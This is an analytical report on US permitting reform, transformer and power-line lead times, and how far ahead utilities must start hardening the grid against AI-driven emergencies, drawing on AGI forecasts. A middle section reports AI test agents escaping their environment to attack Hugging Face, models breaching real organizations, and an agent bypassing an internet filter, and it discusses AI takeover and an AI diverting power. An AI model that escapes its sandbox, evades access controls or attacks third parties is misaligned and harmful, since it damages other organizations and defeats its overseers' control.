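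The council had withdrawn its government-wide NEPA regulations that April, which left each agency to write its own procedures. A tax and spending law passed in July lets a developer pay 125 percent of the cost of a review to get a deadline of one year for an impact statement or 180 days for an assessment.

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* describes as the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. The House had passed it 249–176 two days earlier. Four provisions matter most for the grid.

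- **Deadlines.** Agencies get two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment. Congress had set the same limits in 2023, but agencies could extend them after consulting the applicant. Fisher (2026), in *America’s Private Sector Is Ready to Build*, explains that the bill as introduced required the applicant's consent. It also barred the head of an agency that was 60 days late from traveling more than 25 miles on official business until the work was done.
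- **Lawsuits.** Opponents have 150 days to challenge a review instead of six years. Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that a court that finds a NEPA violation can send the approval back for correction within 180 days, but the project can continue meanwhile. Judges can still halt work under some other laws, so the firm expects opponents to rely more on endangered species and public land claims.
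- **Federal power over routes.** FERC could previously override a state only inside corridors that the Department of Energy had designated. Hayes (2026), in *America Needs Permitting Reform, Not a Federal Power Grab*, objects that the bill removes this limit for qualifying lines and lets federal regulators make states pay for them.
- **Existing corridors.** Certain grid upgrades along existing routes no longer need environmental or historic-preservation review, according to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). This should help utilities that want to strengthen a line they already have.

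Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk* reports an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that lines that used to take a decade or more could take half as long. The group opposed the bill as a whole, so it had little reason to exaggerate this benefit. But the estimate is a forecast, and the law is too new to have shortened any project. The council's statistics stop in 2024, before the Supreme Court ruling.

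The median review time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024. Fisher credits part of that fall to the deadlines Congress set in 2023, but the median had already reached 2.5 years by 2021. The council cautions that many reviews finished in recent years began under the old rules. Fisher also reports that agencies miss more than half of their deadlines.

### How fast permission can come

Germany's SuedLink, a direct-current line about 700 kilometers long, was supposed to link the windy north to the industrial south by 2022. After protests against overhead lines, a 2015 law gave priority to underground cables, and planners had to start planning the route again. The developers have since moved completion to late 2028. Such delays are not unusual in other countries. The online energy publication illuminem cites the International Energy Agency for a range of 5 to 13 years for a single extra-high-voltage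 overhead line.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany needed terminals to import liquefied natural gas by ship. Parliament passed a law that let officials skip environmental impact assessments for the terminals and shortened the time for objections. The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened that December, less than ten months after the chancellor announced the plan. Germany could move that fast because it rented a ship that already carried the processing equipment. If it had needed to order one from a shipyard, the faster permit would have saved little time.

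In April 2025 the U.S. Department of the Interior introduced emergency procedures for oil, gas, mining and some other energy projects, allowing about 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 for an environmental impact statement. In May it finished assessing a uranium mine in Utah in 11 days. The mine had operated before, so there was less to study than on 550 miles of new route. A review that quick can miss damage that officials would want to avoid, and it gives tribes and neighbors almost no time to respond.

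In a grid emergency, officials could probably suspend most environmental reviews within days or weeks. Land disputes would take longer to resolve, because landowners along a line's route have property rights. Temporary lines along roads or across government land would avoid some of these disputes.

### After the permits

Crews can't do most work on a transformer, breaker or line while it is live, so the owner needs the grid operator's permission to switch it off. In much of the United States, operators concentrate planned outages in spring and autumn, when mild weather keeps demand low. If a part arrives in June, installation may have to wait until September.

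This limits how fast a utility can protect many sites. Suppose 20 substations each need a three-week outage, and operators allow ten weeks of outages each spring and each autumn. One crew can finish three substations a season:

20 ÷ 3 = 6.7, so seven seasons, or three and a half years

A second crew would cut this to four seasons, or two years, provided the grid could spare equipment at two substations at once. The utility could also reduce the number of later outages by installing a blocking device, a wall and new relays during the same outage. In a crisis, operators could allow work in summer or winter, but the risk of blackouts would be greater while the equipment was off.

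The same contractors build power lines, solar farms and data center connections and repair storm damage. Line workers usually train for three to four years, and specialists who set and test protective relays are in short supply too. A national program that began everywhere at once would bid up wages and take crews from other projects, some of which also strengthen the grid.

New equipment then needs testing. Technicians check that each relay opens the right breaker, because a wiring mistake could black out the area the substation serves. Testing takes weeks at an ordinary substation and longer for large direct-current equipment. SunZia's owner energized the line in 2025 and was still testing it in March 2026.

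### Permits or equipment?

Politicians who supported the 2026 law described permitting as the obstacle. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that over a trillion dollars of projects were waiting on permits, and Fisher cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey of up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. These totals cover far more than the grid, and they don't show how soon the projects would be finished once permitted, since a developer waiting for a permit may also be waiting for a transformer.

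The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental rules, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delays. The Niskanen Center's *Evidence-based recommendations for overcoming barriers to federal transmission permitting* supports faster permits but lists other problems, including poor planning between regions, disputes over who pays, and financial incentives to build small local projects instead of large ones.

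American companies finished nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage line in 2013, but construction has since fallen to a small fraction of that, according to *Fewer New Miles* (2025) by ACEG, a coalition that campaigns for more transmission. Federal reviews were no faster in 2013 than in the early 2020s, so slower reviews can't explain the decline.

For hardening, the answer depends on the type of project.

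| Project | Time for permission | Wait for equipment | What usually sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall at an existing substation | Weeks to a year (estimate) | Short | Local permit or outage |
| Transformer at an existing substation | Up to a year (estimate) | 2.5 to 4 years | Transformer |
| New substation | 1 to 3 years (estimate) | 2.5 to 4 years | Transformer, unless neighbors or officials object |
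| Short line without a federal impact statement | No national figures | Up to 4 years if it needs a large transformer | Probably equipment |
| Long line with a federal impact statement | Median 3.7 years for the federal review alone | Up to 4 years, partly at the same time | Permission |
| Transformer factory | At most about 9 months at South Boston | 2 to 4 years for machines | Machines and construction |

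Apart from small jobs such as walls, permission is usually the main limit only for long lines, and even there the wait for equipment can come on top of it. A developer may not want to buy a large transformer for a line that officials might reject. If it waits for the federal decision, the median review, a four-year transformer order and four months of installation take:

3.7 + 4 + 0.3 = 8 years

If the developer orders the transformer a year before the decision, it arrives as the three years of construction end, and the total falls to 7 years. Ordering earlier would save no more time, because construction would still take three years after the decision. A developer that reserved a factory slot and chose the exact design later would lose less if officials rejected the line. The new law might also make developers more willing to order early, because in most cases it stops a later administration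 from canceling a permit already in effect.

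## How much warning an AI emergency would give

Hardening work takes from a few weeks for temporary barriers to more than a decade for a long power line. Whether utilities have time for the slower projects depends on when AI systems able to cause a grid emergency appear and how long before the emergency someone with authority over the grid recognizes the danger. Forecasters have often estimated when such systems will appear, but rarely how early the danger would be recognized.

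### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined how AI systems might become superhuman within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

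In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. An automated coder would not necessarily be able to attack a grid, but it would speed up AI research, so more dangerous systems might follow quickly.

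The group's August update shows how much these dates depend on the inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.25 doublings

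4.25 × 5 = 21 months

That puts the automated coder in May 2028. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found speed-ups as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 with the 5-month doubling time, reaching the automated coder takes almost nine doublings, which moves the date to spring 2030.

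The group's forecast timelines became much shorter in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029, and all the group's model forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent.

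The revision took 12 weeks, less time than the hypothetical utility allowed for approving the funding and writing its transformer specification. A utility that tied its orders to the latest forecast would keep changing its plans.

The November forecast is not settled. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report before publication, and Mother Jones notes that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, found only a small acceleration on a similar measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's records of real research work show that its systems handle far shorter tasks than the fast forecasts predict, and that the gap widened between June and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group is right about the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

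Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The experts' median for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80 percent, so the experts' forecast amounts to roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050:

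0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The institute set a high bar, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, are about a single system that passes a list of tests. The tests for its "weakly general" question include school mathematics and an old video game, and those for its main question include using a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

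| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Unclear whether it allowed for a deliberate slowdown |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60 percent by January 2030, 80 percent by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
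| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI | Medians of 2050 and 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

These milestones do not predict when an AI emergency would occur. An AI could be dangerous to a utility decades before it met the institute's definition, because attacking a grid takes skill in hacking, planning and perhaps persuasion, not in every office job. Naam's evidence is also less reassuring about attacks than about research, because an attacker can use an AI that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, while a company wants one that reliably finishes its work.

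### From a forecast to a warning

Even if an AI emergency is forecast to be decades away, utilities may have little time to prepare if they wait for proof of the danger. Suppose a system able to disable a regional grid appears in January 2032. Utilities that act on forecasts in January 2027 have five years to prepare, while those that wait for proof that arrives in July 2031 have six months. If the system appeared in 2050 instead, utilities that waited for proof would still have only six months if it arrived equally late.

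Proof can be slow to arrive because a few companies hold the best evidence. METR needed Anthropic's permission to do its study, and most readers still can't check the result. A utility asking its regulator to pay for spare transformers would have even less evidence to present.

The length of the warning also depends on the kind of emergency. For a takeover attempt, it depends on how quickly AI improves once it automates its own research. Brendan Halstead's August adjustments show how uncertain that is. In many of his simulations, he capped the time from an automated coder to AI better than top experts at two, five or ten years. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, because he thought unknown bottlenecks might rule out the shortest takeoffs.

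Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Mother Jones calls the view that a takeover could come within months an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect the danger to be a few years away.

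For attacks planned with AI, the warning is roughly the time between a company showing that its restricted model has a dangerous skill and someone releasing a comparable model that anyone can download. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put this gap at a few months at most in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) claims that Chinese downloadable models soon matched Mythos, an Anthropic model whose exceptional hacking ability alarmed bankers in April. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any Chinese model had caught up with it. Even if the gap were a year, a utility that ordered a transformer on the day Mythos appeared would still be waiting for it long after criminals had an equivalent model.

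### How quickly laboratories noticed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16.

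Small Wars Journal reports that the incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, which turned up three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests dated back to April. The earliest break-in may therefore have gone unnoticed for about three months.

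Both companies ran the tests themselves and had records of what their agents did. A utility that found an intruder in its network would have no such records and would have to work out whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent from someone's runaway test. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. Its agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not treat people as obstacles. The early stages of a real attempt might therefore look like another accident.

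The pauses that followed were short. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of that kind until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by November 26. The releases suggest that the pause lasted no more than about two months, though they don't prove that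 OpenAI had resumed everything.

In two weeks to two months, a utility could post guards, build temporary barriers and agree with its neighbors on who would get which spare, but it could not build a permanent wall at most sites. A much longer pause in AI development would help every slow project, because each month of it would add a month to the time available to build transformers, factories and power lines. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary decisions by individual companies, whose rivals could carry on.

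### Hardening against a far more capable system

Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that AI systems emerging from a loop of automated research could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", as quoted by Mother Jones. If she is right, physically protecting transformers will not decide the outcome. According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, such a system would probably find a better method of attack than any that people could think of. On this view, the attacks that planners prepare for are not the ones the system would use.

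Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts in *My response to AI 2027* that many defenses look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But the AI 2027 scenario assumes that technology advances enormously within a few years, and he points out that defenders would have that technology too. His argument works only if the defenders' AI systems are really on their side. If most of those systems came from the same company and the same training, they might share the attacker's aims.

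Grid hardening has an advantage over some other defenses because parts of it don't require anyone to outthink the attacker. Nobody can hack a spare transformer in a warehouse or a breaker that a worker opens by hand. An AI that exists only as software would have to reach them through robots or people it had recruited, which takes longer and is easier to notice. The LessWrong objection also applies less to spares and backup power than to a wall or a pulse filter, because spares and backup power help whatever the method of attack.

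These measures would not stop an AI system that controlled factories and armed drones, because it could destroy the spare equipment too or win without attacking the grid. Hardening is useful mainly while AI systems are dangerous but still need human help or can still be defeated. Halstead's simulations allow for that period to last three months or five years. Utilities will get little from walls they haven't already built if it lasts three months. Over five years, they will face many smaller attacks and accidents in which a hardened grid helps substantially.

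### Could AI shorten the lead times?

AI that capable might also help people build power transformers faster. Lifland expects a similar effect on a larger scale, and he shortened his takeoff forecast partly to account for AI automating hardware production.

Much of a transformer project is office work that AI could speed up. Suppose the hypothetical utility's 58-month project consists of 6 months for the money and specification, 36 in the factory's queue, 12 for design, construction and delivery, and 4 for installation. AI might cut the first step to 2 months and take 3 months out of the design work:

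2 + 36 + 9 + 4 = 51 months

The saving is only 7 months, because the queue is unchanged. Now suppose that faster design also frees enough engineers for the factory to raise its output by half. The same orders clear in 24 months:

2 + 24 + 9 + 4 = 39 months

That is a third less than before, but still more than three years. These guesses are generous, because insulation would dry no faster, winders would still need training, and the specialized machines for a new factory would still take two to four years to arrive.

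AI could also speed up parts of permitting by drafting an environmental impact statement in days and checking a utility's application for mistakes. But biologists would still have to survey some sites in the right season, and tribes and landowners would need time to respond. Faster permitting wouldn't speed up most substation projects much, because they wait longer for equipment than for permits.

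The larger savings would need AI-run factories and robots that can do a winder's job. These might well arrive, but probably no sooner than the dangerous systems. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI spreads slowly through the economy because companies have to build products around it, change how they work and satisfy regulators. They point out that attackers can skip these steps. If they are right, AI will probably speed up attacks on the grid before it speeds up transformer production. As of 2026, AI has not obviously shortened lead times.

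AI could help sooner with smaller jobs that use existing equipment. It could compare the spares of a hundred utilities, plan transport routes and check relay settings, a job only a few specialists now do. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend using AI to probe the defenses of power grids and other under-protected organizations before attackers do. A utility could start that within weeks.

### The grid as an off switch

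Cutting the power is an obvious last resort against an AI system that is out of control. People counting on that option might object to hardening the grid, because a grid that is hard to break may also be hard to shut down. Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds in any case.

Most kinds of hardening protect the grid from damage without making it harder for operators to switch off. A wall that stops bullets doesn't stop an operator from opening a breaker, and spare transformers do nothing until somebody installs them. A well-protected grid may even be easier to shut down selectively, since operators who still control their breakers can disconnect one data center without blacking out nearby hospitals. If an intruder locked them out of the control center, they would need staff who could open breakers at the site. Small Wars Journal suggests that a failure to plan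 for manual shutdown and restart may have worsened the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast.

The objection is stronger for backup power, because a data center with its own generators, batteries and fuel can run through a regional blackout. Governments could address this separately from the rest of the grid by requiring hand-operated disconnect switches on both the generators and the grid connection, and by leaving AI data centers off priority lists for fuel. Even so, copies of an AI system might already be running elsewhere, perhaps in another country.

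Even an AI system that spared the parts of the grid it depended on might cut off its opponents or divert electricity to itself. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, includes AI systems that disrupt infrastructure to get more power among the possible harms. Ordinary walls and spare equipment would help if a system tried to cut off its opponents. To stop it from diverting electricity, operators would need secure controls and the ability to disconnect a customer by hand.

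### Which emergencies hardening helps with

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that society should prepare for the spread of dangerous AI capabilities as well as try to prevent it. They describe measures that make a harmful use less likely, measures that stop it from succeeding, and measures that limit the damage afterward. Prosecuting hackers belongs to the first group, a substation wall to the second and a spare transformer to the third. For attacks on infrastructure, their examples of limiting the damage include redundancy and plans for rapid repair. They give these as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work.

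Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restricting access to AI gives governments only a few months, they should use that time to make society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. But most of their examples concern software, which companies can patch in days or weeks. A few months would be enough to fix a utility's worst security holes, but would cover less than a tenth of a four-year wait for a large transformer.

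Hardening helps most against people who use AI to plan attacks. They would still need rifles, drones or malware, and the defenses against those don't depend on who did the planning. AI might help small groups choose the right substations and strike several on the same night. That possibility makes shared spares more valuable and gives planners more reason to study the loss of several sites at once.

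Hardening helps somewhat less against AI agents that break into a utility by accident or on their own initiative. Walls and neutral blocking devices don't stop an intruder in the control system. But agents could damage equipment by switching it wrongly, and then spare relays, manual controls and spare transformers would shorten the outage. Jackson expects many incidents that fall between an AI-driven boom and human extinction and cost anywhere from millions to billions of dollars. He argues that a country that recovers quickly from them keeps more of the benefits of AI.

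An article in Small Wars Journal warns that an AI-enabled attack could hit many places at once and leave little outside help available, so local spares and stored fuel would matter more than they do after a hurricane.

Protection against a nuclear pulse would matter only if the crisis led to nuclear war, and nobody has a good estimate of that probability.

How much a hardened grid would help against a takeover attempt depends on how strong the AI system is. Keeping hospitals, telephones and government offices powered for a few extra weeks might let people defeat an early, clumsy attempt. A later attempt by a system with its own factories and power supply would probably succeed with or without a hardened grid.

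Mowshowitz warns against plans that need more time than an emergency in 2027 would allow, and equally against plans that fail if nothing happens that year. A transformer ordered now would arrive around 2030, which is too late if the emergency comes in 2027. A utility could prepare for both cases by ordering the transformer and getting ready this winter to work without it, with guards, temporary barriers and crews trained to operate switches by hand.

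## Which defenses have to start years ahead

A utility can post guards within days of a warning, but it can't get a large transformer that fast. To decide which other defenses can wait, a planner needs to know how long each one takes and how much warning an emergency might give.

### The start-date rule

Call the completion time D and the warning time W. A utility has to start a defense D before the day it needs it, and the warning comes W before that day. So the work has to start at least this long before the first warning:

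D − W

A utility can wait for a warning before it starts building a defense only if the work will take no longer than the warning time. If a wall takes 24 months to build and the warning comes 12 months ahead, the utility has to start a year before anyone notices the danger.

D − W is a minimum because people rarely act on the day a warning arrives. If executives spend three months arguing over whether the danger is real, a 12-month warning leaves only nine months to act.

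If a utility orders a transformer on December 4, 2026, a lead time of 128 weeks, the mid-2025 survey average, would put delivery on May 18, 2029. A lead time of 160 weeks would put it on December 28, 2029. Installation takes about four more months, so the transformer would enter service in September 2029 or late April 2030.

Those dates assume that the utility already has the money and a finished specification. If it decides to buy only on December 4 and then takes six months to place the order, the dates move to March and October 2030. A four-year wait is safer to assume for the largest units, and in that case the project takes 58 months and the transformer is ready in October 2031.

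With one year's warning of an emergency, the utility would have that transformer in time only if it had decided to buy it 46 months before the warning. In any emergency before October 2031, it would have to rely on the transformers it already owns or has on order.

### Defenses by completion time

The table sorts defenses by the longest time in each range, because a utility that plans on the shortest will often finish late. Each time is for one site in peacetime, counted from the decision to act, and many are rough estimates.

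| Group | Defense | Completion time | What sets the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Guards and police patrols | Days to weeks | Finding vetted guards |
| Days to weeks | Rented generators | Days, if any are free | Rental companies' stock |
| Days to weeks | Temporary barriers | Weeks | Safe access beside live equipment |
| Days to weeks | Priority contracts for fuel and generators | Weeks | Negotiation |
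| Months | Repair contracts, small parts and drills | Weeks to months | Staff time |
| Months | Moving and connecting a spare already in storage | 1 to 3 weeks if built for fast transport, otherwise 2 months or more | Transport |
| Months | Procedures for solar storms | Months | Writing and practice |
| Months | Cameras, lights and sensors | 3 to 12 months | Purchasing and installation |
| One to two years | New relay settings | 6 to 18 months | Specialist engineers |
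| One to two years | Permanent walls | 6 to 24 months | Local permit or outage |
| One to two years | Surge protectors, filters and grounding | 1 to 2 years | Site study and outage |
| One to two years | Neutral blocking device | 1 to 2 years | Site study and outage |
| One to two years | Large diesel generator | 1 to 2 years, plus installation | Factory queue |
| Two to five years | Shielded relay module | 18 months to 3 years | Engineering and outages |
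| Two to five years | Shielded regional control room | 3 years or more | Construction |
| Two to five years | New transformer factory | 2 to 4 years to the first unit | Machines and construction |
| Two to five years | Spare transformer not yet ordered | 39 to 58 months | Factory queue |
| Two to five years | New substation | About 58 months | Transformer |
| Longer | Long transmission line | 7 to 8 years from the start of federal review | Permission |
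| Longer | Common transformer designs | About 15 years at one utility | Agreement among engineers |

A defense takes longer when a utility wants it at many sites. If one crew has to fit 20 three-week outages into spring and autumn seasons of ten weeks each, it finishes three sites a season and needs three and a half years. With a year of studies and purchasing beforehand, a program of neutral blocking devices takes about four and a half years, nearly as long as a transformer. Ten spare transformers from a factory that can deliver one every six months would take more than nine years:

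58 + 9 × 6 = 112 months

Two recent approvals show how early a utility has to propose a power line. In September 2026, New York regulators approved a $3.3 billion, 90-mile line that should improve the supply to the southern part of the state by 2030, according to Walton (2026), in *New York regulators approve 90-mile transmission line*. In 2023, Texas lawmakers passed a plan to bring more power to the Permian Basin, the state's main oil region. Texas Public Radio's *Texas regulators approve two massive West Texas transmission lines* (2026) reports that the first two lines, together more than 400 miles long, won approval in August 2026. Construction can begin unless landowners win in court. The Texas developers therefore needed about three years to get permission, even though companies build lines more readily there than in most states.

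### A month, a year or three years of warning

The next table applies the rule to each defense's longest completion time. It gives the number of months before the warning by which work has to start.

| Defense | D (months) | Warning of 1 month | Warning of 1 year | Warning of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary barriers | 1 | Can wait | Can wait | Can wait |
| Cameras and sensors | 12 | 11 | Can wait | Can wait |
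| Permanent wall or neutral blocking device | 24 | 23 | 12 | Can wait |
| Shielded relay module | 36 | 35 | 24 | Can wait |
| Blocking devices at 20 sites | 54 | 53 | 42 | 18 |
| Transformer factory | 48 | 47 | 36 | 12 |
| Spare transformer | 58 | 57 | 46 | 22 |
| Long transmission line | 96 | 95 | 84 | 60 |

With a month's warning, a utility can do little except post guards, put up temporary barriers and rent whatever generators are still available. Even for the barriers, an engineer has to mark beforehand where they can safely stand.

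A year is long enough to install cameras, practice new procedures and build walls at the easier sites. Work on blocking devices, shielded relays and walls at harder sites would still have to start first. So would work on large generators, because their lead time alone can take the whole year.

If a utility will get three years' warning, it could wait until then to start protecting any single existing substation. It would still have to start before the warning on spare transformers, new substations, factories, long lines and programs covering many sites. Even the shortest estimate for getting a spare transformer, 39 months, exceeds three years. People who disagree about how much warning AI will give can therefore agree that any utility wanting spares should order them before the warning comes.

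But ordering a transformer now doesn't guarantee it will arrive in time. If the emergency comes in January 2029, 25 months after a decision in December 2026, a wall or a blocking device started this winter could be ready, but a new transformer would come too late. If the emergency comes in January 2033, the utility can decide on the transformer as late as March 2028. Nobody can tell a utility which date to plan for, so it has reason to start some of the quick work now along with the slow work.

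### Shortening the path in advance

A utility can cut much of the 58 months without buying any extra transformers. The prepared times below are estimates for a group of utilities that has reserved one production slot every six months.

| Step | Starting from nothing (months) | After preparation (months) | What the group prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and specification | 6 | 0 | A budget approved in advance and a standard design |
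| Factory queue | 36 | Up to 6 | Reserved slots |
| Design, construction and delivery | 12 | 9 | Finished engineering and a surveyed route |
| Installation and testing | 4 | 2 | A foundation and connections ready for the transformer |
| Total | 58 | Up to 17 | |

Seventeen months is still too long for a one-year warning, so in that case the group needs a finished transformer in storage, which crews can install in weeks or a few months. But preparation makes a three-year warning easily long enough, and it speeds up the replacement of transformers lost in an attack without warning.

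**Reserved slots.** Power developers already buy production slots at a premium before choosing a site, according to pv magazine, though neither that article nor the Reuters report behind it gives the size of the premium. Utilities can get much the same result with a long contract. Sweden's grid operator signed an eight-year agreement for transformers of up to 750 MVA, with deliveries from 2027 to 2032 (Industrial News' *Hitachi Energy signs 8-year transformer and reactor order with Svenska kraftnät*). Finland's operator ordered seven 400 MVA units in June 2026 from a factory still under construction, with an option to buy two more (Transformer Technology's *Hitachi Energy and Fingrid Sign Agreement for Seven 400 kV Power Transformers* (2026)). American utilities could use similar options to buy emergency spares.

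Small utilities can do this too. In September 2025, Middle Tennessee Electric's *2029–2031 Blanket Power Transformer Design and Construction Specifications RFP* (2025) invited bids for six to nine transformers, two or three a year, with the first delivery more than three years away. Bidders could offer a fixed price or one that rises by a stated formula. The largest carries about 67 MVA, so none meets the Department of Energy's definition of a large transformer, but the same method would work for bigger units.

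A reserved slot is easy to use if no emergency comes. Imagine again ten utilities that own 60 similar transformers, each lasting about 40 years. They need 1.5 replacements a year:

60 ÷ 40 = 1.5

One production slot every six months gives a buyer two transformers a year, enough for ordinary replacements and an extra spare every second year. After an attack, the buyer could send the next few units to the damaged substations and put off the planned replacements.

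Reservations made early enough can also add factory capacity. McDonnell (2026), in *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing*, reports that Hitachi Energy invests in new transformer capacity only when it has customers to support it. The German utility E.ON made such a commitment in a deal worth up to $700 million (Hitachi Energy (2025)). Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, told McDonnell that customers who still buy one transaction at a time would "be lucky to get a slot". He has an interest in long contracts, but Brandon Logan of the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, quoted in the Reuters report, also says selling future slots helps manufacturers pay for expansion. A reservation for 2031 might lead to a larger factory, whereas one for 2028 mostly delays another customer's order.

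**Standard designs.** Middle Tennessee Electric asked for only two transformer designs, which differ in size and lower voltage. A spare can replace any transformer of the same design, and a manufacturer can reuse the drawings. Schierenbeck says that technology companies have become willing to accept standard equipment for data centers. Utilities with older, more varied substations will find it harder to standardize. They could begin with one common pair of voltages, such as 345 to 138 kV.

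Whole substations can also follow a standard design. In July 2026, *Draft Determinations* (2026) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, considered adding modular substations to the equipment that companies can reserve in advance. Factories assemble these substations in sections, and owners can sometimes move them to another site. Ofgem cautioned that repairs after a fault may be harder and outages longer than at a conventional substation, and that the design may leave little room for expansion. Companies mostly use them at 132 kV and below, so they are more promising as substitutes for small substations than for the largest ones.

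Utilities can finish some engineering before an emergency. At a 2024 workshop for the Texas grid operator, Hitachi Energy (2024) advised buyers of 765 kV equipment, the highest voltage used in the United States, to have a prototype designed and built in advance. Few suppliers have proven designs at that voltage. A group of utilities could pay for one design for a common type of large spare transformer, build one unit and run it for several years. The factory could then build more transformers from a design whose faults it had already found. At existing substations, preparing drawings in advance for barriers and the placement of blocking devices would save months of engineering at little cost.

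A utility can apply for permission to build a wall long before it commits to paying for construction. Many permits lapse if work doesn't begin within a set time, so the utility has to keep renewing them. Getting permission is the slowest step in building a long power line, but it costs far less than construction. That makes it worth doing even if the utility may not build the line for years. Foundations for a second transformer are cheap to add while a contractor is already at the site. Utilities can also survey a transport route now and update the survey when a bridge closes.

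**Stored materials.** Core steel lasts for years in a dry warehouse. A stock would keep a factory running through an interruption in supply, but it would not move an order up the queue. Copper and steel account for more than half the cost of a transformer, so a stock of both for ten units would cost tens of millions of dollars. A manufacturer or the federal government would have to hold it, since utilities don't build transformers.

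Utilities can also keep retired equipment. An old transformer that still passes its tests fits its original site, and storing it costs little compared with buying a new one. Some developers already refurbish older units while they wait for new ones, according to Reuters. An old unit may fail sooner and waste more energy, but it could carry a reduced load while a factory builds a new one.

### The price of acting too early

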